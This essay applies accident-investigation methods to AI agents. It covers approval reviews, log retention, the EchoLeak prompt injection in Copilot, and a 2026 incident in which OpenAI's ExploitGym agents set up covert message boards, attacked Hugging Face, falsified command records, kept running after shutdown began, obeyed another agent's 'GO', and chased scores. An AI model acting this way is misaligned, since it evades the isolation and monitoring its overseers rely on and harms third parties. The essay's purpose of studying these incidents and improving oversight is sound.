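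A company could easily miss this effect if it looked only at average results. In the following example, with invented numbers, a professional judges 1,000 cases alone and 1,000 similar cases with AI advice.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cases in which the AI is right | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 cases in which the AI is wrong | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 (80%) | 895 (89.5%) |

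Overall accuracy improves by almost ten percentage points, so the company would probably be pleased. But in the cases where the AI is wrong, the professional now makes 60 mistakes instead of 20. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. If its errors are concentrated among the rarest and most serious illnesses, for instance, average accuracy could rise while more patients die.

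A useful experiment therefore compares professionals with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice on equally difficult cases. If the AI is wrong half the time, the experimenter will get more data, but participants will soon learn to distrust it. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught far more of the automation's misses when its reliability kept changing. A study with frequent errors could therefore overestimate how well people catch them at work.

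Approving an agent's actions poses a similar problem. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. The driving experiments that the NTSB cited suggest that people often miss even obvious hazards when hazards are rare, and these harmful requests are rarer than the hazards in those experiments. The comparison is loose because a reviewer can take longer to examine a request than a driver can to spot a hazard, though a reviewer with 100 requests to get through may not take that time.

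A record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the agent's requests. To test whether the reviewer catches bad requests, a company could plant some that would do no harm if approved, and count how many the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refuses all of 59 such requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate for similar requests is below 5 per cent. The planted requests should be almost as rare as real bad requests, or the reviewer will start to look for them. It may be easier to restrict the agent's permissions so that it asks less often, and only about things that matter.

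Many companies may have less oversight than this. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises a 2026 risk report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The report found that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees. METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents do.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

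An agent leaves a different kind of trail from a car's. Its log can contain the exact text it received and produced, along with each "tool call", a request to run a command, open a page or use some other program. An investigator would work roughly as follows:

1. Preserve the logs, and note the exact version of the model, its settings and the software around it.
2. Collect everything the agent received: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web pages, emails or files it read.
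3. Put the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results in order of time.
4. Compare the tool calls with records from the systems on the other end, since a log may show a request without showing its effect.
5. Add the people: what the operator's screen displayed, what they approved or refused and how quickly, and who received each alert.
6. Find the points at which somebody could have intervened, and work out what that person knew then.

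The first step is urgent because logs, like security camera footage, may be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. If a victim notices the damage after six weeks, the transcript may be gone. The researchers propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation begins, with longer storage for risky uses such as handling someone's money. Because full logs contain private information, they suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the rest on request.

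Their list of records covers the agent and its tools thoroughly but includes little about the people, so the fifth step needs its own evidence. An approval log without the screen the operator saw is like a record that Royal Majesty's officers went to the receiver every hour. Such a record would show that the officers were in front of the warning, but not whether they read it.

### A framework for agent incidents

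Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from human factors, including HFACS, to find causes, which they sort into three groups. Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything.

| Group | What it covers | In EchoLeak |
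|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The surrounding code neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the disclosure |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The email was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action | Copilot either failed to tell the instructions from a user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway |

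The last row leaves open the same kind of question as the Air France 447 stall warning, which the pilots either missed or disbelieved. If the model confused the two sources, better labelling of untrusted text might help. If it distinguished them and complied anyway, the developer would have to change how it responds. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which had happened. An investigator would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to try to find out.

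The term "cognitive error" refers here to flaws that anyone can observe in an agent's output, and it does not imply that the agent has a mind. Sorting these errors by type preserves differences that the word "bug" would hide. For example, when a developer asks an agent to add payments to a website, the agent might overlook code that already exists, which is a failure of observation, or build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one is available, which is a failure of decision.

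System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had begun to flatter users. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the problem. The case resembles the accidents that led Hollnagel to develop FRAM because no one would have rejected any single change.

The framework's biggest gap for analysing a breakdown involving people is that its three groups have no separate place for a manager who removed a reviewer, or for a responder who saw an alert and let the agent continue. HFACS, by contrast, has levels for supervision and for the organisation. An investigator using the framework would have to add these people to the analysis, perhaps with a CAST diagram of who controlled whom. The framework is also new and largely untried. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*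 (2026), which includes it in a review of the field, describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent.

### Hugging Face: what OpenAI's staff knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them exercises from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

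OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August. Together they give this account of what OpenAI's staff saw.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
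| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline and closed the weakness they had found |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
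| 11 to 13 July | Nobody connected OpenAI's agents with the attack on Hugging Face | |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

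Somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board by 27 June, two weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent on 5 July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Lion Air similarly failed to pass on important information when its maintenance log left out how the earlier crew had regained control. At OpenAI, the repair also wiped the message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

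Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. That may be fair, but readers of the table know in hindsight which alerts mattered. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a security alarm during a run would have seemed less strange than one elsewhere. To judge the decision of 27 June, an investigator would need to know how many such alerts the on-call staff had seen, how many had proved harmless, and what they would have lost by stopping the run.

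OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". The summary's wording means that staff fell short, not just that an earlier response was possible, so it needs evidence about what was reasonable at the time.

The visibility lesson applies here even though the agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain English, because OpenAI was not running the monitors that read such reasoning during these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the version it tested included those improvements, the result partly reflects hindsight.

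A page is also useful only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the responders had correctly traced the alert. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than asking them to decide whether a real problem is serious enough to stop the run, because the run now stops by default when they are unsure. The rule would have changed the outcome in June only if the system had ranked that alert among the most severe.

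Stopping the agents took ten days. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by the 23rd, but it then found another copy running and stopped it on the 29th. Operators who expect one command to stop everything should test it in advance.

The strongest support for the lesson about limits comes from the tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This comparison, which isn't available for most car crashes, does not prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour, because agents also spend longer on difficult tasks and have more time to find the board. But OpenAI concluded that the agents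 had lacked a safe way to give up, and it is now training models to report a broken task or stop.

Agents did develop some habits of a good team, but with each other. METR found that they had agreed on words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work. In one case, an agent paused because an action seemed to be outside its task, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to direct it, posted "GO".

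### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, so it was bound to overrepresent agents that had taken part. OpenAI later provided a broader set, chosen because the agents had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, before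 allowing for missing pieces. Individual actions had no recorded times, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI could supply.

The investigators had no such access to the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives a start date of 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. More important than the dates, the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or how training had produced the behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, adds in his summary of the investigation (2026) that they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims. The table of what staff knew therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

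The records had another weakness: the agents had tried to change them. Accident investigations seldom face this problem, since an autopilot does not edit the flight recorder. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in altering a finished transcript, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

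Nobody could read the transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, so they were also operators of an AI system. They were unusually wary ones, but when one of their AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart, they did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

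The investigators caught these errors and a subtler one. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators recognised the problem and had a second AI analyst review the case. They spot-checked the AI's work as far as they could, but for some anecdotes in their report they had not read the transcript closely enough to confirm what happened. They expected other errors remained.

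A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for analysis, had taken part in the attack, and that the method would fail if models were really covering for each other. The investigators had made much the same point. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have. A different company's model would have been a better second reader, though it might share some of the same faults. Without AI, the investigators could have read only a small fraction of the material, so relying on it was sensible even though it was unreliable. This is close to Moray and Inagaki's point that a missed signal does not by itself show complacency.

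### How far the comparison holds

A car's automation has a narrow job, so engineers can list its modes and state the speed above which it will not brake for a stopped vehicle. An agent that can write and run code can act in too many ways to list. OpenAI's staff gave agents an exercise about one piece of software, and some of the agents ended up attacking another company. Designers can still limit what an agent has permission to do, but they cannot describe in advance everything it might attempt within those limits, or warn the operator about each case.

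Models also change much faster than aircraft. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so lessons from a near miss can help crews many years later. When a company retrains a model or edits its standing instructions, the record of the model's past errors may no longer apply. A reviewer who has learned where one version makes errors could look in the wrong places after an update.

The same model can also respond differently to the same request, because the software usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. If a harmful action occurs in one run in 1,000, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Failing to reproduce the event is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong or the problem has gone.

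An agent's written reasoning needs as much care as a cockpit voice recording. METR found that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym would score them. They believed that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had not included that check. This explanation fits what the agents did, but Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to hide its intentions. Training on the reasoning in this way could damage the best record an investigator has.

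Investigators have a great advantage with AI incidents because they can sometimes rerun them. Nobody could put the crew of Air France 447 back in the cockpit with an angle-of-attack display to see whether they would have lowered the nose. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is direct evidence about a design change, which the NTSB could not get for BlueCruise, but it comes from the company whose design was at fault.

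Investigators could use the same method to test whether an agent's written reasoning explains its actions. To find out whether the "GO" message persuaded the hesitant agent, they could restore the transcript to the moment before the message arrived, then run the agent many times with the message and many times without it. If the agent went ahead equally often in both cases, its apparent relief at receiving permission would not explain why it went ahead.

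The outside investigators could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it blocked access to the best evidence about why the system had behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access, on the developer's premises, to the same version of the model and its software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers carry out or review investigations of the most serious ones.

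Rerunning the agents would not explain the staff's decisions. OpenAI can search millions of records of what its agents wrote, but somebody has to interview the people who were on call to learn why the run continued on 27 June. Those people now know how the run ended, and their employer is under investigation. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. The responders' messages from that day would therefore be better evidence than their memories.
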